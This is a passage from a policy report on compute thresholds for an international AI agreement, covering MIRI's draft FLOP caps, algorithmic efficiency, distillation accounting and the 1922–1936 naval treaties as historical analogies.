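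The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the coalition may pause it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also describes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first stage of training. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but the post-training limit restricts how much further anyone may train them. The draft allows for exceptions, such as for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

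A further rule bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At about 10^15 FLOP per second each, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The institute thinks someone might notice a run that long, but admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of that size.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't regard models of that size as dangerous in the relevant sense, but it argues for a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict loss and assume that algorithms and data stay the same.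 A limit set too low would sacrifice useful AI, while one set too high could be catastrophic. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the right decision is to brake. It also expected algorithms to improve during the one or two years before any agreement took effect, which would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable.

The lower number is 10^22 because that is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users won't cross it by accident.

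The institute acknowledges that both thresholds are gambles. The upper one is a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Monitors would probably check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only algorithms from before the agreement. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the lower threshold is a bet that such runs are too small to produce superintelligence even with whatever illicit research has added since.

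The parties could change any of these numbers during the negotiations or afterwards. Scher and colleagues give control of the agreement to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, partly because changes are easier when few governments have to approve them. That would help the coalition lower the cap quickly when algorithms improve, but it would also make the cap easy to raise if both governments lost patience with it.

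#### Other proposed caps

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four of them give specific numbers: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
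|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no number | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no number | no number | no number |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

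The caps on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. The two highest caps differ more in practice than they appear to, because the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can run. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would need more than three years of continuous running to perform 10^27 FLOP. In six months it could perform only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain most developers more than the cap would. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than four months.

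### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose its thresholds, it cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and added that newer data suggested a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* later estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. If negotiators cap training at 10^24 FLOP because they are confident that today's models of that size are safe, and algorithms keep improving, developers could later train more capable models under the same cap.

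| Years after the cap | What a 10^24 run is worth in today's FLOP, at sixfold a year | Cap needed to hold capability constant, at sixfold | The same, at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

After three years at the sixfold rate, a developer could stay under the cap and still match a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the cap below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. Hobbyists might then exceed the cap by accident, and cheating would take so few chips that inspectors would struggle to find them.

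The table assumes that algorithms improve under a cap as fast as they do now. Scher and colleagues want to prevent that by also restricting research. Their cap depends heavily on those restrictions working, and research is harder to monitor than chips. The sixfold figure is also an average, and techniques that save a lot of compute in a very large run may save less in a small one.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold may already be outdated. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not exceed it, and an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. If so, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, although some were the most capable anyone had released. Anthropic probably still has duties under the law because of its largest models. The EU's lower threshold may well cover many of the models that did not exceed 10^26,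 but Anthropic also said that some had used considerably less than that.

A cap as low as MIRI's gives less cause for alarm. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer techniques have cut the requirement about threefold. By his estimate, matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times what the MIRI draft allows. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, however, that margin would disappear in about two and a half years.

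### Compute that the count leaves out

A developer can also stay under a limit by getting some of a model's capability from compute that doesn't count toward its total. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". More generally, developers use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, for training new ones.

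A rule of thumb shows how much a count can miss. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Producing text takes about 2. Suppose that a teacher with 500 billion parameters, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters then trains on them:

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
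- Writing the training text takes 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP.

If only the first figure counts, the MIRI draft would allow the student model, subject to approval and monitoring. If the text counts too, the total is just over 10^24 FLOP and the draft would prohibit the student model. People could still use the existing teacher, since the agreement lets them keep using old models.

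Laws differ in how they treat compute spent on synthetic data and distillation. The EU AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. New York's law, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the student model cost more than $5 million. All of these approaches have gaps. A developer may not know how much compute went into text it bought or collected from the web, and adding the teacher model's training compute to every student's total would give even tiny models enormous totals.

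The unit is also ambiguous. A FLOP threshold normally counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The TPP measure in export rules corrects for this by multiplying the operation rate by the number of bits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists such accounting problems among the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds, along with the uncertain effects of compute used after pre-training.

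### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a compute cap might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks for evidence of this in 36 improvements to pre-training used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and recorded the total speed of the hardware, where the information was available.

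Many of the improvements took very little compute. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across chips, ran on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

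Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. The MIRI draft allows twice that many chips without monitoring, so its chip rule alone would have left most of these innovations possible, which is a good reason for the draft to restrict research directly.

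The result could understate or overstate the damage a compute cap would have done. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale, so the real compute needs were higher and a cap would have done more damage than the count suggests. But researchers with few chips would have limited the damage by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and looking for ideas that take little compute to test. The study excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept private, as well as all improvements to post-training. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

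Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might then slow algorithmic progress more than it would now. The MIRI draft limits a single training run to 10^24 FLOP, but Barnett's totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so researchers could stay within the draft's limit by splitting the same work into smaller runs.

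### Thresholds that follow the largest run

As training runs grow, more models pass a fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. These forecasts depend on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude, so the count above 10^26 may turn out lower.

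A threshold tied to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. A small agency could closely examine that many models, but not hundreds. New dangers also tend to appear first in the leading models, so it makes sense to focus on them.

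But the rule controls only how many models the agency examines, so the models it exempts can keep getting more dangerous. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold, the largest exempt model each year uses the equivalent of 30 times as much compute as the year before, after adjusting for efficiency. After two years the factor is 900. Under a fixed threshold it would still be 36. Society may have learned to cope with some of what last year's models can do, which would make it reasonable to exempt models with those abilities, but not a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

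The rule also depends on the size of the largest training run, which developers don't have to publish. If outsiders overestimate it, the threshold will be too high, and if they don't know about the run, the threshold will be too low. One company could also release its competitors from their duties by training an enormous model, even a bad one.

### The case for a fixed number

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that a developer can check before training starts whether a run will exceed it. Regulators would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that nobody can measure these until the model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. By contrast, a developer planning to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can multiply the two numbers together, then by six, to find that the run will take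 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

The developer also doesn't need to know anything about its rivals. A cap of 10^24 FLOP stays the same however many chips anyone else buys, so it cannot ratchet upwards as loose mutual caps can. This is a major advantage if the aim is to stop everyone short of a dangerous capability, because under a relative limit both sides can reach it together.

Somebody has to revise a fixed FLOP number over time, and revision is much more urgent for a cap than for a threshold. If a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence leaves its cap unchanged while algorithms improve, it may fail completely. Negotiators could write the revisions in from the start, for example by cutting the cap to a third of its level each year unless the parties agree otherwise. Such a cap would change over time but would still not depend on what any rival built. But the negotiators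 would have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, and published estimates differ by a factor of two.

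## The Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed both the ratios between the world's leading battle fleets and the total size of each. It is the clearest historical example of a ratio with a ceiling, and it lasted until the end of 1936. A London treaty in 1930 extended the system to smaller warships, and another in 1936 dropped the totals.

### Three building programmes

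After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive plans for capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The United States had finished one ship of a 16-ship programme dating from 1916 and was building the other 15. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), Japan wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old. To keep 16 ships that young, it would have needed to add two a year indefinitely. Britain had recently completed HMS *Hood*, the largest warship afloat, and had begun spending on four successors.

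Britain and Japan both expected to lose a naval race with the United States. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that British output fell by 9.7% in 1921. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Austen Chamberlain, had little doubt that the Americans would outbuild Britain. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the Japanese navy, thought Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. The United States could outbuild them both but might not choose to, because American politicians weren't eager to pay for a race either. Senator William Borah led a campaign in Congress for a conference on naval cuts, and President Warren Harding, who had at first resisted the idea, invited the other naval powers to Washington.

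### What Hughes proposed

The conference opened on 12 November 1921. Delegates expected the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, to give a welcome speech, but he instead named the ships he wanted each country to scrap. His reasoning, recorded in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), resembles Richardson's model of an arms race. He told the delegates that "one program inevitably leads to another" and that the race would continue as long as the rivals could afford it. He thought regulating the competition was hopeless and wanted to end it.

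Under his plan, all three countries would stop building capital ships for at least ten years, abandon the ones under construction and scrap many of the old ones. The Spectator (1921) put the number abandoned or scrapped at 66, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The United States would give up about 846,000 tons, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000. Counting unfinished ships, that was a little over 60% of the American fleet, about 60% of the Japanese and half of the British. The American total included 15 new ships on which the government had already spent more than $330 million.

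Hughes based the proportions on existing strength, and he counted ships under construction according to how far the work had got. When the time came to replace old ships, the United States and Britain could each have up to 500,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. He proposed the same ratio for smaller warships:

- 450,000, 450,000 and 270,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers
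- 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons of submarines
- 80,000, 80,000 and 48,000 tons of aircraft carriers

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because commercial aircraft could easily be adapted for naval use. AI chips raise the same difficulty, since a company can use the same chip to serve customers or to train its next model.

### The terms of the 1922 treaty

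The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these maximum tonnages, as printed in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Capital ships, as a ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
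| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | no total | no total | no total | no total | no total |

Histories, including one by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, often give the French and Italian shares as 1.75. That figure would be correct for 175,000 tons if the American total were still the 500,000 tons in Hughes's first proposal.

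According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the totals rose by 5% during the talks because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship paid for largely by donations from schoolchildren. In return, the Americans completed two more modern battleships, and Britain was allowed to build two. When a treaty fixes the ratio between countries, an exception for one tends to lead to exceptions for the others.

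The treaty listed by name every capital ship that each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to sink or break up all their others, except that each could convert one at a time into a target ship. They had six months to make the ships unfit for combat and eighteen to finish disposing of them. No country could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old ship, but the treaty barred most other improvements to its armour and main guns.

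The limits on total tonnage prevented the growth that a ratio alone would have allowed, and the unequal shares kept Japan from catching up. The fleets were to reach the exact ratio only as new ships replaced old ones. Once the permitted new ships were finished, Britain would have 558,950 tons, the United States 525,850 and Japan 301,320, a ratio of roughly 5.3:5:2.9.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. A ship's weight depends on how much fuel it carries, and American ships needed a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific. The Americans objected to counting it, so the treaty measured new ships fully equipped but without fuel. Governments negotiating how to count AI chips would likewise each have reason to favour the method that made their own stock look small.

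The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others the name, size and important construction dates of each replacement ship. These reports were good enough for counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but were much less reliable for checking a ship's weight.

The closing articles of the Washington treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States), provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice to end it. The negotiators had therefore planned for revision, but any change to the totals would need every party's agreement.

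### Sixty percent or seventy

The hardest argument at Washington was over Japan's share. Japanese planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70% the size of America's, and American planners insisted on no more than 60%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In public, Katō asked only for "slightly greater than 60 percent", according to a cable in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. Hughes told the ambassador to do his utmost to keep the Japanese government from insisting on any change.

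The difference between 60% and 70% mattered because both navies expected to fight in the western Pacific, near Japan, where the American fleet would be the attacker. A common rule of thumb was that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough.

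Japanese doctrine also relied on weakening the American fleet before the main battle. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* traces this strategy to an instructor at Japan's naval staff college, who by 1904 had planned for repeated attacks on a fleet approaching Japan. To meet the American fleet on equal terms, Japan would have to destroy 30% of it on its way across the ocean if the Japanese fleet started at 70% of its size, or 40% if it started at 60%.

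No pair of fleets could satisfy both Japanese and American planners. Japan demanded a fleet at least 0.7 times the size of the American one, and the United States demanded a fleet at least 1.67 times the size of the Japanese one. The product of the two multiples is about 1.17, so each round of building to meet them would have made both fleets about a sixth larger, as with the mutual minimums worked out earlier.

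Katō accepted 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, but Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong but not for Singapore, which lay outside the area. Japan accepted it for Formosa and several island groups.

Without better bases, an American fleet would arrive in Japanese waters short of supplies and with nowhere nearby to repair damage. If it lost a seventh of its fighting strength this way, a Japanese fleet with 60% of its original strength would have 70% of its remaining strength in the battle that Japan's planners had in mind. Nobody knew how large the loss would actually be, which may have helped the two sides agree, because each government could tell its admirals that it had got what it needed.

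Some admirals were not persuaded. An American critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, no relation to Katō Tomosaburō, declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted 60%, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in a U.S. Naval Institute article.

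#### What the code-breakers contributed

Hughes knew more about Japan's position than Katō realised. A small American code-breaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, including one that gave the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The Americans could therefore hold out for 60%, fairly confident that the Japanese would not walk away.

The historian John Ferris, in the US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, credits the bureau with helping to bring Japan down from 70% but thinks the result might have been the same without it. Britain also supported 60%, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's lowest figure. The intelligence may have done more harm later, when the public learned of it around 1931. Ferris argues that the news discredited the treaties and the Japanese politicians who had signed them.

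### Competition moves to cruisers and carriers

Hughes had wanted totals for every class of warship, but the treaty set none for cruisers, destroyers or submarines because the conference could not agree on them. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, which France refused to give up. For warships other than capital ships and carriers, the treaty limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and the guns on new ships, to 8 inches.

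Those figures came from an existing class of British cruisers. Countries could build as many cruisers as they liked, but only up to a certain size, so they had good reason to build them as large as the rules allowed. This soon led to a new type, the heavy cruiser or "treaty cruiser", with 8-inch guns and an official weight at or near 10,000 tons.

By the end of 1929 Britain and its dominions had laid down 15 heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns), Japan 12 and the United States 8. The Washington treaty limited Japan to 60% of American battleship tonnage, but Japan had started 50% more heavy cruisers than the United States. Congress had authorised eight in the mid-1920s but initially funded only two. According to Dingman, in the years after the treaty Britain began nearly twice as much warship tonnage as its two main rivals combined. Ferris estimates that the ratio of real naval strength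 between Britain, the United States and Japan shifted from 5:5:3 to almost 5:4:3.

Most of this shift was legal, and it took resources that might otherwise have gone into battleships. Total building was still probably much lower than it would have been without the treaty. But a limit on one kind of weapon makes the unrestricted kinds more attractive, and a compute agreement that capped training runs but not research would create a similar incentive.

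Aircraft carriers became a higher priority for a different reason. The treaty did limit each country's total carrier tonnage, but the limits were far above what anyone owned in 1922. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) points out that navies had used nearly all of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances, so the treaty steered them towards carriers. The treaty also let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

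The two American ships displaced about 36,000 tons each. The US Navy justified the extra weight by using the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships against air and submarine attack, and it continued to list both carriers at 33,000 tons.

Japan exceeded the limits by much more. Ferris estimates that its modern heavy cruisers were about 33% over their declared weight, a total of 35,000 tons, and says inexperience in design may explain part of the excess. With the hidden tonnage included, Japan's heavy cruisers together weighed about as much as Britain's.

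### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a second conference, at Geneva, to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to the smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away. Japan asked for 70% again, but the main quarrel was between Britain and the United States, which had already accepted equality with each other.

Britain and the United States disagreed about how large the cruiser totals should be. Britain was willing to apply the ratio to cruisers if the totals allowed the fleet it thought it needed. The American delegation knew that Congress would never pay for a navy of that size, so equality on British terms would have left the United States behind in practice. It wanted Britain to accept a lower total that the United States would actually build. Britain also preferred many smaller cruisers, while the United States wanted large ones that could operate across the Pacific.

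The talks collapsed, partly because of bad temper and poor preparation. An American admiral had threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth", and the chief American diplomat lost his temper with the British in public. But even with better manners, the United States and Britain would still have disagreed about how large their fleets should be, although they agreed on a ratio of 1:1.

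### The London ratios of 1930

The stock market crash of 1929 made another attempt more attractive. The Washington treaty allowed governments to start replacing their battleships in 1931, but few wanted to pay for new ones. At London they agreed not to begin any replacements from 1931 to 1936, under the first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps). Britain also agreed to scrap five capital ships and the United States three. Japan turned one into a training ship, which it later rebuilt and used in the Second World War.

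The new treaty set totals for the smaller ships of the United States, Britain and Japan:

| Type | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
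| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan got almost exactly the overall 70% it had asked for but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. The treaty allowed the Americans 18, the British 15 and the Japanese 12. The United States had first asked for 21. British negotiators warned that if it insisted on more than 18, Japan would want more than 12, and Britain would have to raise its demand too. Each country had based its minimum partly on what the others would have.

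The British diplomat Robert Craigie quietly suggested a way for Japan to accept the cruiser figures. The Americans would delay three of their 18 heavy cruisers, so that Japan's heavy cruiser force would be about 72% of the American one in 1935 and wouldn't fall to near 60% until after the treaty expired. The two governments could argue about the long-term ratio at the next conference. Britain's code-breakers were reading every delegation's telegrams, and Craigie used the telegrams to judge what both sides would tolerate.

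#### The escalator clause

France and Italy did not accept the new totals for smaller ships. This worried Britain, which had promised to limit its cruisers and destroyers while two European navies remained free to expand theirs. Article 21 of the treaty, known as the escalator clause, therefore allowed the United States, Britain or Japan to raise its tonnage if it judged that new building by an outside country materially affected its security. A country using the clause first had to tell the other two how much it needed and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

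Suppose France built more submarines and Britain responded by adding 15,000 tons of destroyers, or 10% of its destroyer allowance. The United States could then add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550, even if neither felt threatened by France. The ratio between the three would stay the same, but their destroyer ceilings would all rise by a tenth. The clause made it easier for Britain to sign, but it also made the ceilings depend on what other countries built and how readily the three felt threatened. Two governments that agreed on a ratio for AI compute would need a way to handle the same problem, because other countries can also buy chips.

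#### The fight over ratification in Japan

The compromise divided the Japanese government. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a newspaper report that Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, told the prime minister that 60% in heavy cruisers and a ban on new submarines before 1936 were unacceptable. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, replied that rejecting the treaty would start an arms race that Japan could not win. Hamaguchi won the argument only with the emperor's help. Six weeks after the treaty's final approval, a gunman shot him, and he died of his injuries the following year. Katō Kanji and his allies gradually pushed the treaty's supporters out of senior positions in the navy.

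### Japan leaves and the totals lapse

By the mid-1930s Japan wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. This would have kept a ceiling but abolished the ratio. Britain and the United States refused, arguing that they had to defend interests in more than one ocean while Japan had to defend them in only one. With equal fleets, Japan would be stronger wherever it was likely to fight. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936.

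Japan's economy was only about 18% as large as America's, according to Naval Gazing, so 60% was far more than it could expect to hold in an unrestricted race. Katō Tomosaburō had understood this in 1922. His successors believed that American wealth would matter little if American politicians were unwilling to spend it, and for several years the evidence supported them. The United States did not build up to its treaty limits in the 1920s, and Congress did not approve a programme to reach those limits, with more than a hundred new ships, until 1934.

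The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936 without Japan. It dropped the limits on total tonnage and on the number of ships. It still limited the size of each type of ship, including 35,000 tons for battleships, 23,000 for carriers and 8,000 for new cruisers, and it required each party to tell the others its building plans in advance. It also limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if Japan or Italy failed to accept it. Japan declined, so the limit went back to 16. In 1938 the three signatories raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons because Japan would not say what it was building.

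The 1936 treaty resembled a rule that caps the performance of individual chips without limiting how many a country may own. It could still prevent an expensive contest to build the biggest ship, but it did not limit the size of fleets. A separate British-German agreement in 1935 had already pegged the size of Germany's navy to that of Britain's.

### What the treaties achieved

According to Dingman, historians today broadly agree that the treaties saved money and improved relations for a time. After 1922 the navies scrapped their ships as required, and governments cut naval budgets. The treaty's share of the saving is less clear, because Britain was in a deep slump and Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships, so all three programmes would probably have shrunk anyway. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued in 1927 that each country's finances were the real limit on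 its navy. But without a treaty, each government would have had to cut first and hope that its rivals followed.

Later judgements of the treaties depended heavily on who had suffered in the war. Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian, blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and he thought the US Navy would have been better prepared without them. A group of Japanese historians writing in the 1960s implied instead that Japan had prospered under the treaties and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals.

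Ferris thinks the London treaty of 1930 started Japan toward war, because the fight over it turned the navy against liberal politicians. He thinks it would have been better if Japan's navy had wrecked the conference. Britain and the United States would then have signed a treaty with each other and replaced their battleships on schedule, and Japan would have fallen far below 60% and learned the limits of its power. This is possible, but Congress would have had to pay for a large building programme at the start of the Depression, after a decade of refusing to fund even the ships the treaties allowed.

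Extra tonnage might not have ended Japan's resentment. In 1930 Japan got nearly 70% overall and equality in submarines, yet Katō Kanji's faction still treated the result as a defeat. Dingman argues that years of negotiation had turned fleet ratios into measures of national status. If so, raising Japan's ratio from 60% to 70% would not have removed the main grievance, because any ratio below 100% marked Japan as inferior.

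Maurer and Maurer give politics more weight than the ratio. In 1921 all three governments faced voters or financiers who wanted lower spending, and Britain and Japan feared what the United States would build if the talks failed. By the mid-1930s Americans had turned inward, and Japanese leaders no longer believed the threat of an American build-up. Governments had also begun to see warship spending as a way out of the Depression rather than a burden on recovery.

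This best explains the timing, because Japan's battleship ratio was 60% both when it signed in 1922 and when it gave notice in 1934. Even so, the ratio was a simple complaint for the treaty's opponents to campaign on, and the expiry date made the treaty easy to leave.

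## Fleets pegged to a rival's fleet

Before the First World War, Britain set the size of its navy by the size of its rivals' navies. It announced each standard unilaterally, without an agreement on the ratio or the totals. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed on a ratio but not on a fixed total. These cases help test two common claims about relative limits: that announcing a ratio deters a rival by making its effort futile, and that a ratio without a total allows fleets to grow.

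### From two rivals to one

In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which adopted the "two-power standard", a commitment to keep at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then France's and Russia's. The Act paid for ten new battleships and 38 cruisers. Ministers hoped the programme's size would discourage competition, but France and Russia kept building, and within five years Britain had approved another large programme.

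By the early 1900s, Britain was struggling to keep to the standard in new ships. Hansard (1905), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that from 1900 to 1904 Britain laid down 13 battleships, Germany 10, and France and Russia 6 each. Germany and either France or Russia had therefore laid down 16 together. Britain still had a large lead in older ships.

Winston Churchill, First Lord of the Admiralty and so the minister responsible for the navy, publicly gave up the standard on 18 March 1912. In his speech, printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912), he said the rule had made sense when Britain's two strongest rivals were also the two most likely to fight it together, but the main danger was now the German navy, which was under one government and close to British shores. He thought the old rule would give Britain too small a fleet if it counted only European navies. People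 had begun to include the United States to justify a larger fleet, and he thought this had deprived the rule of "much of its good sense".

Churchill's replacement was a 60% margin over Germany in dreadnoughts, the fast, heavily armed battleships named after HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906. He said the Admiralty had already been following this standard for some years. He warned that 60% would not be enough for long, because it relied on Britain's many good older battleships. As those aged, the margin in new ships would have to rise, so Britain would have to build faster even if Germany did not.

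### Tirpitz's two thirds

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted two German capital ships for every three British ones, according to Bönker (2015) in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected the threat to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. A 1906 German law provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four for the next four years.

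Britain and Germany could not both have the ratio they wanted, because a German fleet with two thirds of Britain's strength would have left Britain with only 1.5 times Germany's, and Britain wanted 1.6. As with the American and Japanese demands at Washington, each round of catching up would have made both fleets larger, here by about 7%. With 48 ships, Britain could tolerate 30 German ones, only two fewer than the 32 Tirpitz wanted.

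The History Learning Site, a website for schools, lists the dreadnoughts each country added. The figures leave out battlecruisers:

| Year | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
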